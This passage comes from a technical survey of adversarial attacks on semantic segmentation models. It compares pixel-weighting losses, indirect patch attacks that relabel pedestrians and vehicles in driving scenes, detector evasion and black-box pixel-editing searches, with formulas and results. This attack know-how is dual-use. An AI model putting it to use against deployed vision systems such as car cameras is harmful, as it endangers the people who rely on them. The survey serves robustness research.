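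In tests on Pascal VOC with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, 100 steps of PGD reduced the mIoU of an undefended DeepLabV3 model to 6.79%. SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. The gradient's direction also changed less from step to step under CosPGD than under the other two. In one example, PGD and SegPGD spread one of the image's real classes over most of the picture, so the region that belonged to that class stayed correct and still counted toward the score. CosPGD changed that region to a third class.

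Croce and colleagues obtained a smooth weight by changing the loss itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions by measuring how far each lies from their average. Between the model's prediction and the correct label it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. From their formula for its gradient, the loss works exactly like cross-entropy with the weight

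$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{p_y}\right)$$

This weight is 0.35 when the correct class has all the probability, 0.08 when it has 5%, and zero in the limit where it has none. They point out that a vanishing gradient would hinder an attack on an image classifier, which has only one label to change. In segmentation, it lets the attack focus on other pixels.

TsallisPGD, the attack that Matyasko and colleagues published in 2026, has an adjustable weight. Its loss is the Tsallis cross-entropy, with a parameter $q$:

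$$L_q(p_y) = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $p_y$ is $-p_y^{-q}$. The derivative of ordinary cross-entropy is $-1/p_y$, so the weight is their ratio, $p_y^{\,1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. When $q=0$, the weight is $p_y$.

Since the cross-entropy gradient is roughly proportional to $1-p_y$, the pixel's push is roughly proportional to $p_y^{\,1-q}(1-p_y)$. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

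$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} = \frac{1}{1-p_y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The attack pushes hardest on pixels where the correct class has a probability of 75% when $q=-2$, and 50% when $q=0$. At $q=1$, that probability falls to zero, which is the original flaw. TsallisPGD increases $q$ linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts by focusing on pixels that the model classifies correctly with fair confidence and ends as plain cross-entropy.

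The table compares how strongly a pixel influences the attack under each rule. The influence of a narrowly correct pixel, with 60% probability on the correct class, is set to 1. For every pixel, the remaining probability is assumed to be on a single wrong class. The CosPGD row is calculated with the weight fixed within each step.

| Attack | Confidently correct (95%) | Narrowly correct (60%) | Fooled (5%) |
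|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.13 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.13 | 1 | 0.8 |
| CosPGD | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.15 | 1 | 0.6 |
| TsallisPGD, first step | 0.50 | 1 | 0.001 |
| TsallisPGD, halfway | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |

The attacks differ mainly in the last column. Only TsallisPGD also substantially increases the push from the confidently correct pixel, to about four times its value under plain cross-entropy at the first step. The effect of the Jensen-Shannon loss looks mild at 5%, but the push keeps weakening as the pixel gets worse, falling to 0.03 at 0.1%, where plain cross-entropy gives 2.5.

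### Easy pixels first, or confident ones?

Once fooled pixels have lost their weight, the attacker still has to decide which correct pixels to work on. With a limited budget it seems natural to take the easiest. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, did this with a tool that defenders had developed. A pixel's certified radius is the largest L2 change that provably can't alter its label, in a smoothed model that averages predictions over many noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the smoothed model gives the correct label a probability of $p_A$, the radius is

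$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A pixel at 60% has a radius of $0.25\sigma$ and a pixel at 99% has one of $2.33\sigma$. The attack gives more weight to pixels with smaller radii, and it cut pixel accuracy by up to 50% more than PGD did. The price is running the model on many noisy copies to estimate the radii.

In *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) weight pixels using the model's prediction itself, which takes less computation. They multiply each pixel's loss by $e^{E}$, where $E$ is the entropy of its class probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model spreads them. The road pixel at 59%, 40% and 1% gets a weight of 2.1, and a pixel at 98%, 1% and 1% gets 1.1. Three other measures of uncertainty gave almost the same results. They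 drop a misclassified pixel from the loss only when the model gives the wrong label a probability of at least 75%. Until then the attack keeps pushing the pixel away from the correct label, which helps prevent the reversals that occur with a hard mask.

EroSeg, from Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, begins with the easy pixels and spreads to the rest. It starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below $\tau_0 = 0.8$, then raises the threshold at each step $t$:

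$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

EroSeg sets $\beta = 0.8$, which gives a threshold of 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five. The rationale is that a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so the attack should first cause errors in vulnerable pixels and let those errors spread. On Pascal VOC, EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3% within ten steps at 8/255, and did better than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every number of steps from 3 to 50.

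These results come from undefended models, on which a strong attack has little room to outperform others. Song, Zhou and colleagues also trained models on EroSeg's adversarial images. Under 20 steps of PGD, a DeepLabV3 model trained this way had an mIoU of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% after training on PGD's own images. But this test used PGD with plain cross-entropy, the weak attack that the later ones were designed to improve on. An earlier defence, DDC-AT, had also looked robust under weak attacks, but Croce and colleagues reduced its pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC to 0.2% with a perturbation limit of only 2/255.

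EroSeg starts with easy pixels and moves on to confident ones, while TsallisPGD starts with confident pixels and works down. Their starting points overlap at 75% confidence, where TsallisPGD initially pushes hardest and which EroSeg also includes from the beginning. At 95% confidence, TsallisPGD gives a pixel some early weight, while EroSeg initially gives it none. Matyasko and colleagues did not include EroSeg in their comparison, and their tests ran for 300 steps, while EroSeg's stopped at 50. Starting with easy pixels may work well in a short attack without being the best plan for a long one.

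Which pixels it is best to focus on also depends on the budget. When Matyasko and colleagues held $q$ fixed on an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, accuracy was lowest with $q=0.5$ at a budget of 4/255, $q=0$ at 8/255 and $q=-1$ at 12/255. Larger budgets favoured more weight on confident pixels, presumably because the attack could then change their predicted classes. The same happened on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, but not on Cityscapes, where the lowest $q$ worked best at the smallest budget. Because no fixed value was best everywhere, they let $q$ vary during the attack.

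### Weighting whole classes

Attackers can also weight pixels by class, which helps when they measure damage by mIoU. Optimising mIoU directly is impractical because it pools all test images, but the average accuracy over classes is a convenient upper bound. A class's accuracy and IoU have the same numerator, but accuracy divides by the pixels in the true mask, while IoU divides by the pixels in either the true or the predicted mask, so IoU can never exceed accuracy.

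Croce and colleagues used this bound to build a balanced version of masked cross-entropy, which divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its true class. On their adversarially trained Pascal VOC model at 12/255, the balanced attack reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced one. But it left pixel accuracy higher, at 36.9% compared with 31.5%, because it caused more errors on small classes and fewer on large ones.

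EroSeg uses a cruder form of this, with weights of 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background. It measures only mIoU, in which background counts as one class of 21 even though it covers most of Pascal VOC. Part of EroSeg's lead may therefore come from the weighting rather than from the order in which it attacks pixels.

### Giving up on the hardest pixels

The attacks described so far keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. ALMA prox, by Rony and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that fools 99% of pixels. Because it can miss the remaining 1%, it ignores the pixels it is least likely to fool, and it also puts less effort into pixels it has already fooled.

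It first measures how far each pixel is from being fooled. If $z_y$ is the correct class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the measure is

$$d = \frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the road pixel with logits of 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0, $d$ is 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1. The model misclassifies the pixel when $d$ falls below zero. Dividing by the spread of the logits keeps $d$ the same if all the logits double.

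If a few pixels never give way, their penalty weights keep growing and inflate the perturbation for the whole image. The attack therefore ranks all pixels by $d$ and leaves out the highest. It keeps every pixel at the first of its $N$ steps and then lowers the share it keeps in a straight line:

$$\text{share kept at step } t = 1 - 0.01\,\frac{t-1}{N-1}$$

On a full-size Cityscapes image of 2.1 million pixels, the attack ignores about 10,000 pixels halfway through and 21,000 at the end. It ranks the pixels again at each step, so it can resume targeting an ignored pixel if another becomes harder to attack.

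Fooled pixels still influence the attack. The slope of the penalty decreases as $d$ falls further below zero, and in the usual case the slope at $d=-1$ is a quarter of the slope at $d=0$. A barely fooled pixel therefore keeps enough weight to stay fooled. A separate factor scales all the constraints together, rising by about 2% per step while fewer than 99% of pixels are fooled and falling by about 2% otherwise.

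### How much the choice matters

Matyasko and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of these losses. They tested six attacks on seven models at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Every attack had 300 steps, one random start and the same APGD step-size control. The budget started at twice its final value and shrank in stages, a technique from Croce and colleagues that keeps an attack from getting stuck. The table gives each attack's average rank, where 1 is the strongest, and the pixel accuracy of the adversarially trained Pascal VOC model under that attack. The model scores 92.7% on clean images.

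| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 89.0% | 53.1% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 88.7% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 88.7% | 38.4% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 88.8% | 34.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 89.2% | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 88.7% | 30.7% |

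TsallisPGD has the best average rank on both measures, but its lead in accuracy over the best of the other five attacks is never more than 0.8 percentage points in any setting. Its lead over plain cross-entropy reaches 22.4 points. Replacing plain cross-entropy therefore matters much more than which of the better replacements is used.

Masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than TsallisPGD in five of the 21 settings, all on PSPNet models and three on Cityscapes. The widest gap was on the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255, where accuracy was 2.7% under masked cross-entropy and 4.1% under TsallisPGD. By mIoU, TsallisPGD lost in eight settings, four to CosPGD, three to masked cross-entropy and one to SegPGD. Leads this small could easily change if the experiments were repeated. The paper reports plain cross-entropy results twice for three of the models, and the two sets of accuracies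 differ by up to 1.6 points, perhaps because of different images or random starts.

At 4/255 on the Pascal VOC model, masked cross-entropy did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues had found that the masked loss worked best at large budgets and the Jensen-Shannon loss at small ones. They suggest that with a large budget, the attack pushes fooled pixels far past the point where their labels change, so it can safely ignore them. With a small budget, by their account, the pixels stay close to that point and return to their correct labels if the loss gives them no weight.

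The step-size method can matter as much as the loss. On this same model at 12/255, 300 steps of CosPGD left 56.6% accuracy when Croce and colleagues ran it with ordinary PGD, and 34.6% when Matyasko and colleagues ran it with APGD and the shrinking budget. Croce and colleagues had to write their own version of CosPGD, so other details may also have differed. But the 22-point gap is as large as the one between plain cross-entropy and TsallisPGD, and it means that part of the advantage Croce and colleagues reported for their own losses came from the better optimiser.

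### Targeted attacks don't share the flaw

In a targeted attack, the same gradient helps the attacker. The attacker minimizes $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the label the attacker wants. The bounds still hold with $p_t$ in place of $p_y$, so the pixel's push is again roughly proportional to $1 - p_t$. As the attack succeeds on a pixel, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the gradient vanishes, whereas success in an untargeted attack moves $p_y$ towards 0, where the gradient is largest.

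With 21 classes, the lower bound on the length of the gradient is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{21}{20}}\,(1-p_t)$$

The gradient of plain cross-entropy is about 0.97 when the target label has a probability of 0.05, and 0.05 when it has a probability of 0.95. Plain cross-entropy therefore performs the soft version of ASMA's selection mentioned earlier. A pixel that has only just changed to the target label, with a probability of 0.4, still has a gradient of at least 0.61, which helps to keep it on that label, whereas ASMA excludes the pixel as soon as it changes.

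Experiments by Rony and colleagues fit this argument. They ran PGD with plain cross-entropy and with a loss based on differences between logits, and searched for the smallest budget at which each fooled 99% of pixels. In untargeted attacks on DeepLabV3+ with Cityscapes, cross-entropy failed on at least half the images, while the logit loss needed a median budget of 17.8/255. When the attacks had to produce a target mask, cross-entropy did better, with a median of 3.5/255 compared with 8.4/255 for the logit loss. The same reversal appears in all four of the paper's main pairings of model and dataset. The target masks were fairly easy, but both losses used the same masks, so their easiness can't explain why cross-entropy went from worse to better.

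The soft selection is weaker than a hard mask when finished pixels greatly outnumber the rest. In the static attacks on glaucoma images described earlier, 94% of output pixels matched the target. If those pixels had a target probability of 0.95 and the other 6% had one of 0.05, the finished pixels would still supply about 45% of the total push under cross-entropy with 21 classes. If the finished pixels had a target probability of 0.99 instead, their share would fall to 14%. A hard mask could therefore still help a targeted cross-entropy attack, but less than it helped Ozbulak and colleagues' static attack, whose loss added up the model's scores.

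Some attacks use intermediate rules. Croce and colleagues note that Metzen and colleagues' 2017 attack stopped optimizing a pixel once the model's confidence in the target class passed a set threshold. The targeted form of CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target, so the weight shrinks as the two get closer. The gradient of the loss shrinks too. Together, these effects give a pixel with a target-class probability of 0.05 about 13,000 times as much influence as one at 0.95, if a single other class has the remaining probability. This is close to a hard mask, and it does little to stop pixels that have reached the target class from changing back.

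There is little direct evidence on which rule best moves pixels to chosen labels. The papers introducing SegPGD, masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon attack, TsallisPGD and EroSeg all measured untargeted success. Agnihotri and colleagues tested CosPGD with targets, but their main targeted experiments were on optical flow, the task of estimating how each point moves between two video frames. CosPGD brought more of the predicted motion close to the target than PGD did. Optical flow has no classes, so this result is only weak evidence about moving pixels from one label to another.

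Some of the untargeted rules would be counterproductive if an attacker simply replaced the correct label with the target label. TsallisPGD's early weight, $p^3$, reduces the effort spent on pixels where the chosen label has a low probability, which are the pixels a targeted attack most needs to change. A pixel whose target label has a probability of 1% would contribute about 100,000 times less than one at 75%. The Jensen-Shannon loss has a milder form of the same problem.

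## How do attacks choose which parts of the image to change?

The attacks described so far choose which output pixels to target but can change any input pixel. An attacker who is trying to fool a car's camera with a sticker, or who can edit only a few pixels, must also choose where in the image to make the changes. The best place may be far from the object the attacker wants to relabel.

### Why a change in one place alters labels elsewhere

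A segmentation model computes each pixel's label from an area of the image called the pixel's receptive field. Early fully convolutional networks (FCNs) stack small filters, so most of what influences a label lies nearby. Later networks add ways to use distant context, which makes them more accurate. PSPNet pools features over large regions, DRN spreads out its filters to cover more of the image, and PSANet connects every position in its feature map to all the others.

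Many newer models are transformers, which combine information through attention. At each position $i$, attention computes a weighted average over all positions $j$:

$$y_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that position $j$ supplies, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. An attacker who controls the image at position $j$ can influence both $v_j$ and $s_{ij}$. With 1,000 positions and equal scores, each position supplies 0.1% of the average. If the attacker raises one position's score by 7, its share rises to 52%.

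### Perturbing one region to relabel another

Krishna Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann used this long reach in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, which they released in 2019 and published in 2020. Their attack has two masks. The perturbation mask $M$ marks the input pixels that the attacker may change, and the fooling mask $F$ marks the output pixels that the attacker wants to relabel. The attack minimises

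$$\sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(t_j, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(\hat{y}_j, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy, $t_j$ is the wanted label and $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's label on the clean image. The first sum pushes the chosen pixels towards their new labels, and the second keeps all the others as they were. In an indirect attack the two masks don't overlap, so the attacker never touches the objects that change class.

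On Cityscapes, the fooling mask covered all eight moving classes: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Each pixel's target label was the nearest static class, such as road or building. One image could therefore have up to eight victim classes and 11 target classes. Nakka and Salzmann used 150 images in which vehicles fill at least 8% of the image. All of them contain cars, but only 23 contain a bus and seven a train, so the results mostly describe the more common classes. They stopped each attack once it had relabelled 90% of the targeted pixels, which makes 90% the practical maximum.

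In one test, the attacker could change any static pixel by up to 0.01 on the 0–1 colour scale, or about 2.6/255. PSPNet and PSANet then gave 85% of the moving-object pixels the labels the attacker wanted. The figure was 79% for DANet (which uses attention), 56% for DRN and 29% for an FCN. At least 99% of the other pixels kept their labels.

The next test used images 1,024 pixels wide and kept the perturbation a minimum distance away from every moving object. The table shows the share of moving-object pixels that the model gave the label the attacker wanted.

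| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The budget here was 50 times larger, at half the colour range, so many of these perturbations are probably visible. But the attack had the same budget against the FCN and still failed almost completely from 50 pixels away.

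### Finding the few patches that matter

To find the best places to perturb, Nakka and Salzmann divided the permitted area into patches and added two penalties to the loss:

$$\lambda_2\sum_{t}\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2 + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$M_t$ marks patch $t$. The first term is a group-sparsity penalty. It penalizes the length of each patch's perturbation rather than the squared length, which drives the perturbation in most patches to zero. The second term discourages large changes anywhere in the image.

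Suppose a patch has a perturbation of length $r$, and each unit of length lowers the attack's loss by $g$. The patch then adds $\lambda_2 r + \lambda_1 r^2 - gr$ to the total, which is lowest at

$$r = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_1}\right)$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=3$, a patch with $g=5$ gets a perturbation of length 1, and one with $g=2$ gets none. If $\lambda_2$ were zero, the attack would change both patches, with perturbations of length 2.5 and 1.

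The attack runs in two stages. On Cityscapes, with patches of 60 by 120 pixels, the first stage uses $\lambda_2=100$ and ranks the patches by the length of their perturbations. The attacker then keeps the strongest patches, sets $\lambda_2$ to zero and optimises again within them. The second stage helps because the penalty also shrinks the perturbation in the good patches, from 2.5 to 1 in the example.

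The table shows how many moving-object pixels the model gave the attacker's chosen label when the attack left most of the permitted area untouched. When 95% of that area is untouched, the attacker can change at most about 24,000 pixels, or roughly three patches.

| Network | 75% untouched | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| DANet | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
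| PSPNet | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |

The attack was better at removing PSANet's original labels than at producing the target labels. With 95% of the area untouched, 70% of the moving-object pixels lost their original label, but only 44% took the target label. On Pascal VOC, where background was the only target class, the same attack changed the labels of 70% of the object pixels and turned 68% into background. This suggests one target class is easier to reach than several, although the datasets differ in other ways, and a Pascal VOC model may tend to label an object as background when it no longer recognises it.

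The search doesn't always find the best perturbation. On Pascal VOC, success against PSANet rose from 68% with 75% of the area untouched to 80% with 90% untouched. Being allowed to change more of the image can't make the best possible attack worse, so the search must have missed a better solution in the 75% test. The perturbations are also fairly strong where they occur. On PSANet with 95% of the area untouched, the largest colour change averaged 0.14, or about 36/255.

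Small patches can evade detectors designed for whole-image attacks. One such detector compares the model's predictions on overlapping crops of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 to 1.00 against whole-image attacks on four networks, but only 0.50 to 0.59 against the adaptive patches. A detector that Nakka and Salzmann built from the networks' internal features scored 0.87 to 1.00 on the patches, but they had trained it on examples of the same attack.

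They didn't compare their chosen patches with the same number of random ones, so it's unclear how much the selection helped. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on placement. They trained a visible patch of 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, to cause errors on many images and models. They placed it near poles, the class that a transformer was least certain about. Across six models, mIoU fell by an average of 11 points with this placement, compared with 5 points for random placement and 4 for the centre of the image. Part of the advantage may come from mIoU's bias towards small regions, since poles often stand near signs and traffic lights.

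An attacker can also look for sensitive regions without gradients. *SeRI* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a black-box method that selects a region of the image, divides it into smaller ones and repeats the search within them.

### Does using more context make a model easier to attack?

Nakka and Salzmann concluded that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they use more context. The evidence that context is the cause is fairly good, because their FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all have the same ResNet-50 base and differ mainly in how they gather distant information. Similarly, a single patch trained to work on any image changed 37% of PSANet's labels and 2% of the FCN's when it covered 1% of the image.

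The link with accuracy is weaker, since a model can evidently use distant information without being accurate. In the appendix to the 2019 version, Nakka and Salzmann also attacked a U-Net that scored only 33.7% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, about half the FCN's score. From 150 pixels away, the attack made the U-Net relabel 47% of moving-object pixels as intended, the same share as for PSANet.

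These networks date from before 2020, but later tests on transformers support the explanation based on context. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150 by 150 pixel patch in one corner of ADE20K images and used DAG to steer the labels of the whole image towards a target mask. They used two kinds of mask. One kept the true outlines but replaced each class with a random class absent from the image. The other consisted of strips of absent classes, unrelated to the shapes in the scene. The table gives the mIoU between the model's output and the target mask, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

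| Model | Attention | Replaced classes | Strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt | none | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| UPerNet with Swin | within local windows | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| SegFormer | whole image | 49.3% | 40.0% |
| Segmenter with ViT | whole image | 74.6% | 64.2% |
| UPerNet with DeiT | whole image | 79.2% | 85.1% |

The three UPerNet models share a final stage but use different networks to extract features, and their match with the replaced classes ranges from 5.9% to 79.2%. Attention seems to matter more than whether a model is a transformer. PoolFormer, which has a transformer's structure but replaces attention with pooling, scored 9.6%. Nonlocal, a convolutional network with attention across the whole image, scored 40.4%. A patch in one corner can therefore make models with this kind of attention output a chosen map of several classes across most of the image.

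Yuan and colleagues also tested the role of attention by limiting the share that any position could contribute to the weighted average to 30%. This reduced the match on SegFormer from 49.3% to 34.1% for replaced classes and from 40.0% to 23.4% for strips, while its mIoU on clean images barely changed. Some of this protection may be misleading, because the limit also flattens the response to large attention scores, which can weaken the gradient the attacker follows.

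Patch size mattered more than position in the experiments on SegFormer. As the patch grew from 100 to 175 pixels wide, the match with replaced classes rose from 31.7% to 55.6%. Moving a 150-pixel patch from a corner to the centre raised the match by only three to six percentage points. Position may matter less when every part of the model's feature map can directly use information from every other part.

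Convolutional models aren't always safe from patches, however. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained a separate patch for each of seven models and placed it at the centre of Cityscapes images. SegFormer's mIoU fell from 0.812 with a random patch to 0.449 with the trained one. Five of the six convolutional models lost between 0.04 and 0.13, but the sixth, BiSeNetV2, fell from 0.684 to 0.299, a larger drop than SegFormer's. Shekhar and colleagues concluded from example images that patches affect convolutional models only locally, but errors near a patch covering 1.9% of the image seem unlikely to explain BiSeNetV2's drop.

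### Searching one class at a time

SegPAR, the black-box attack from August 2026, must find pixels worth changing by trial and error because it can use only the model's final labels. It adapts an earlier attack, RFPAR, which searches the whole image at once. Song and colleagues argue that RFPAR wastes queries on segmentation models because it keeps returning to a few large or easily changed regions and searches too little in the other classes.

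For each class $k$ in the model's first prediction, SegPAR makes a mask $M^k$ of that class's pixels and crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing them. A small neural network, the agent, takes this crop and produces a score for each location and three scores for its colour. The rectangle around a pedestrian also contains road, so SegPAR sets the probability of choosing any location outside the mask to zero. It then samples $n$ locations inside the mask and sets the red, green and blue values at each one to 0 or 255. The attack aims to edit about 5% of the pixels in each predicted class, so even small classes get some of the edits.

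The agent learns from the reward described earlier, which counts net new errors:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{25n}\sum_{i,j} M^k_{i,j}\left(\hat{d}_{i,j}-d_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is 1 if the pixel's current label differs from the model's first prediction and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{d}_{i,j}$ is the same measure after the proposed edits. Suppose the edits fool 100 new pixels, return 30 fooled pixels to their original class and move 20 others from one wrong class to another. RFPAR's reward counts all 150 changes, while SegPAR's reward subtracts the 30 from the 100, giving 70. When the reward stops improving, SegPAR keeps the best edits, resets the agent and continues from the edited image. It makes up to 1,000 queries in total.

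The mask also excludes errors outside an edit's own class from the reward. For example, if a change in the car region makes the model mislabel the road, the reward for the car search doesn't increase. SegPAR therefore doesn't deliberately use the distant effects that indirect attacks depend on.

On 100 Cityscapes images, SegPAR reduced the mIoU of DeepLabv3 from 0.798 to 0.101 by editing 3.33% of the pixels, or about 70,000 in a full-size image. RFPAR reduced it to 0.176 by editing 4.51%. To isolate the effect of searching by class, Song and colleagues gave both attacks RFPAR's older reward and plotted each class's IoU on DeepLabv3. IoU fell faster under SegPAR for most classes, and it dropped sharply within about 200 queries for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders.

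They also ran RFPAR with the new reward, which allows a second comparison. The table gives the mIoU after each attack, with the share of edited pixels in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Whole-image search, old reward | Whole-image search, new reward | Search by class, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 0.176 (4.51%) | 0.210 (3.56%) | 0.101 (3.33%) |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.153 (4.61%) | 0.171 (3.92%) | 0.057 (3.53%) |
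| DeepLabv3, ADE20K | 0.106 (4.50%) | 0.090 (3.48%) | 0.080 (3.29%) |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 0.143 (4.36%) | 0.133 (3.19%) | 0.087 (3.11%) |
| DeepLabv3, Pascal VOC | 0.466 (3.92%) | 0.277 (3.43%) | 0.238 (2.24%) |
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 0.529 (3.99%) | 0.295 (3.13%) | 0.240 (2.29%) |

With the new reward, searching by class cut the remaining mIoU by half or more on Cityscapes. The reduction was much smaller for DeepLabv3 on ADE20K. On Pascal VOC, the new reward accounted for most of the fall in mIoU, although searching by class also needed about a third fewer edits.

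Even these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of searching by class, because SegPAR also samples locations differently and reserves edits for every class. Spreading edits across classes also helps most when attacks are measured by mIoU. An RFPAR variant with the same edit limit for each class would separate these effects.

SegPAR also damaged adversarially trained models, cutting the mIoU of DeepLabv3 trained with the DDC-AT defence from 0.710 to 0.428 on Cityscapes and from 0.828 to 0.297 on Pascal VOC. On undefended models, it was nearly as effective as some white-box attacks under the same limits on edited pixels. But the white-box attacks all used plain cross-entropy loss, so a better loss might put them further ahead.

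Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks against SegPAR, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found with patches. On Cityscapes, editing just under 4% of pixels lowered SegFormer's mIoU from 0.802 to 0.341 and that of SETR, another transformer, from 0.780 to 0.481. Song and colleagues attribute the transformers' greater robustness to their use of global context, which fits the reasoning behind EroSeg by Song, Zhou and colleagues.

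Using context may help a model ignore scattered edits found by trial and error, but make it more vulnerable to a solid patch optimised with gradients. Both teams tested SegFormer, but neither ran both kinds of attack, so the use of gradients alone could also explain the difference.

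## Why is it harder to steer many predictions at once?

An attack on a segmentation model may have to change millions of labels with a single perturbation, whereas an attack on an ordinary image classifier has to change only one. The segmentation attack has far more conditions to meet, a change that helps at one pixel can hurt at another, and the attacker's chosen class at each pixel may have to outscore many others. Only the last difficulty depends directly on the number of classes in the model.

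### Millions of conditions

An attack on a full-size Cityscapes image must meet about 2.1 million conditions, one per pixel. If it met each one independently with a probability of 99.9999%, it would meet all of them only 12% of the time. Most attackers therefore don't require every condition to be met. According to Rony and colleagues, the released code for DAG stops once 99% of pixels are misclassified, because on Cityscapes the attack rarely changes the prediction for every pixel, even after hundreds of steps.

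The number of conditions also rules out some methods that work on classifiers. Attacks on classifiers often give the single condition a penalty weight and find the right value by binary search, which is impractical with two million weights. Attacks on segmentation models also need a lot of memory and time. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute one gradient for a large network at full resolution, and their attack took nearly three minutes per image on the slowest model.

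A larger image has more labels to control, but it also gives the attacker more colour values to change, three for each extra pixel. If each label depended only on the colours at its own position, the attack would split into two million small, separate problems, and a large image would be no harder to attack than a small one. The attacker's targets for different pixels conflict only because their labels depend on shared inputs.

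### When gradients cancel

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how much this sharing could weaken an attack. They treat every output as a separate task, so a segmentation model has one task per pixel. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. They define a model's vulnerability as the largest rise that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over the dataset.

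For a very small perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly. Under an L2 limit, the largest possible increase in the average loss is therefore about the limit multiplied by the length of that loss's gradient. This gradient is the average of the $M$ separate gradients, so its length depends on how closely their directions match. The average of two gradients of equal length is as long as each of them if they point the same way, 71% as long if they are at right angles, and zero if they point in opposite directions.

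The theorem assumes that the tasks' gradients all follow the same distribution, with a mean of zero. It allows each pair of tasks its own correlation, but the result is easier to read if every pair has the same correlation $r$. If $R$ is the average gradient and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared length of a single one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}$$

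The first term in the brackets comes from the $M$ gradients themselves and the second from the $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs. Taking the square root gives

$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}}$$

The table shows this value relative to a single output.

| Outputs attacked | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
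| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 2.1 million | 0.0007 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

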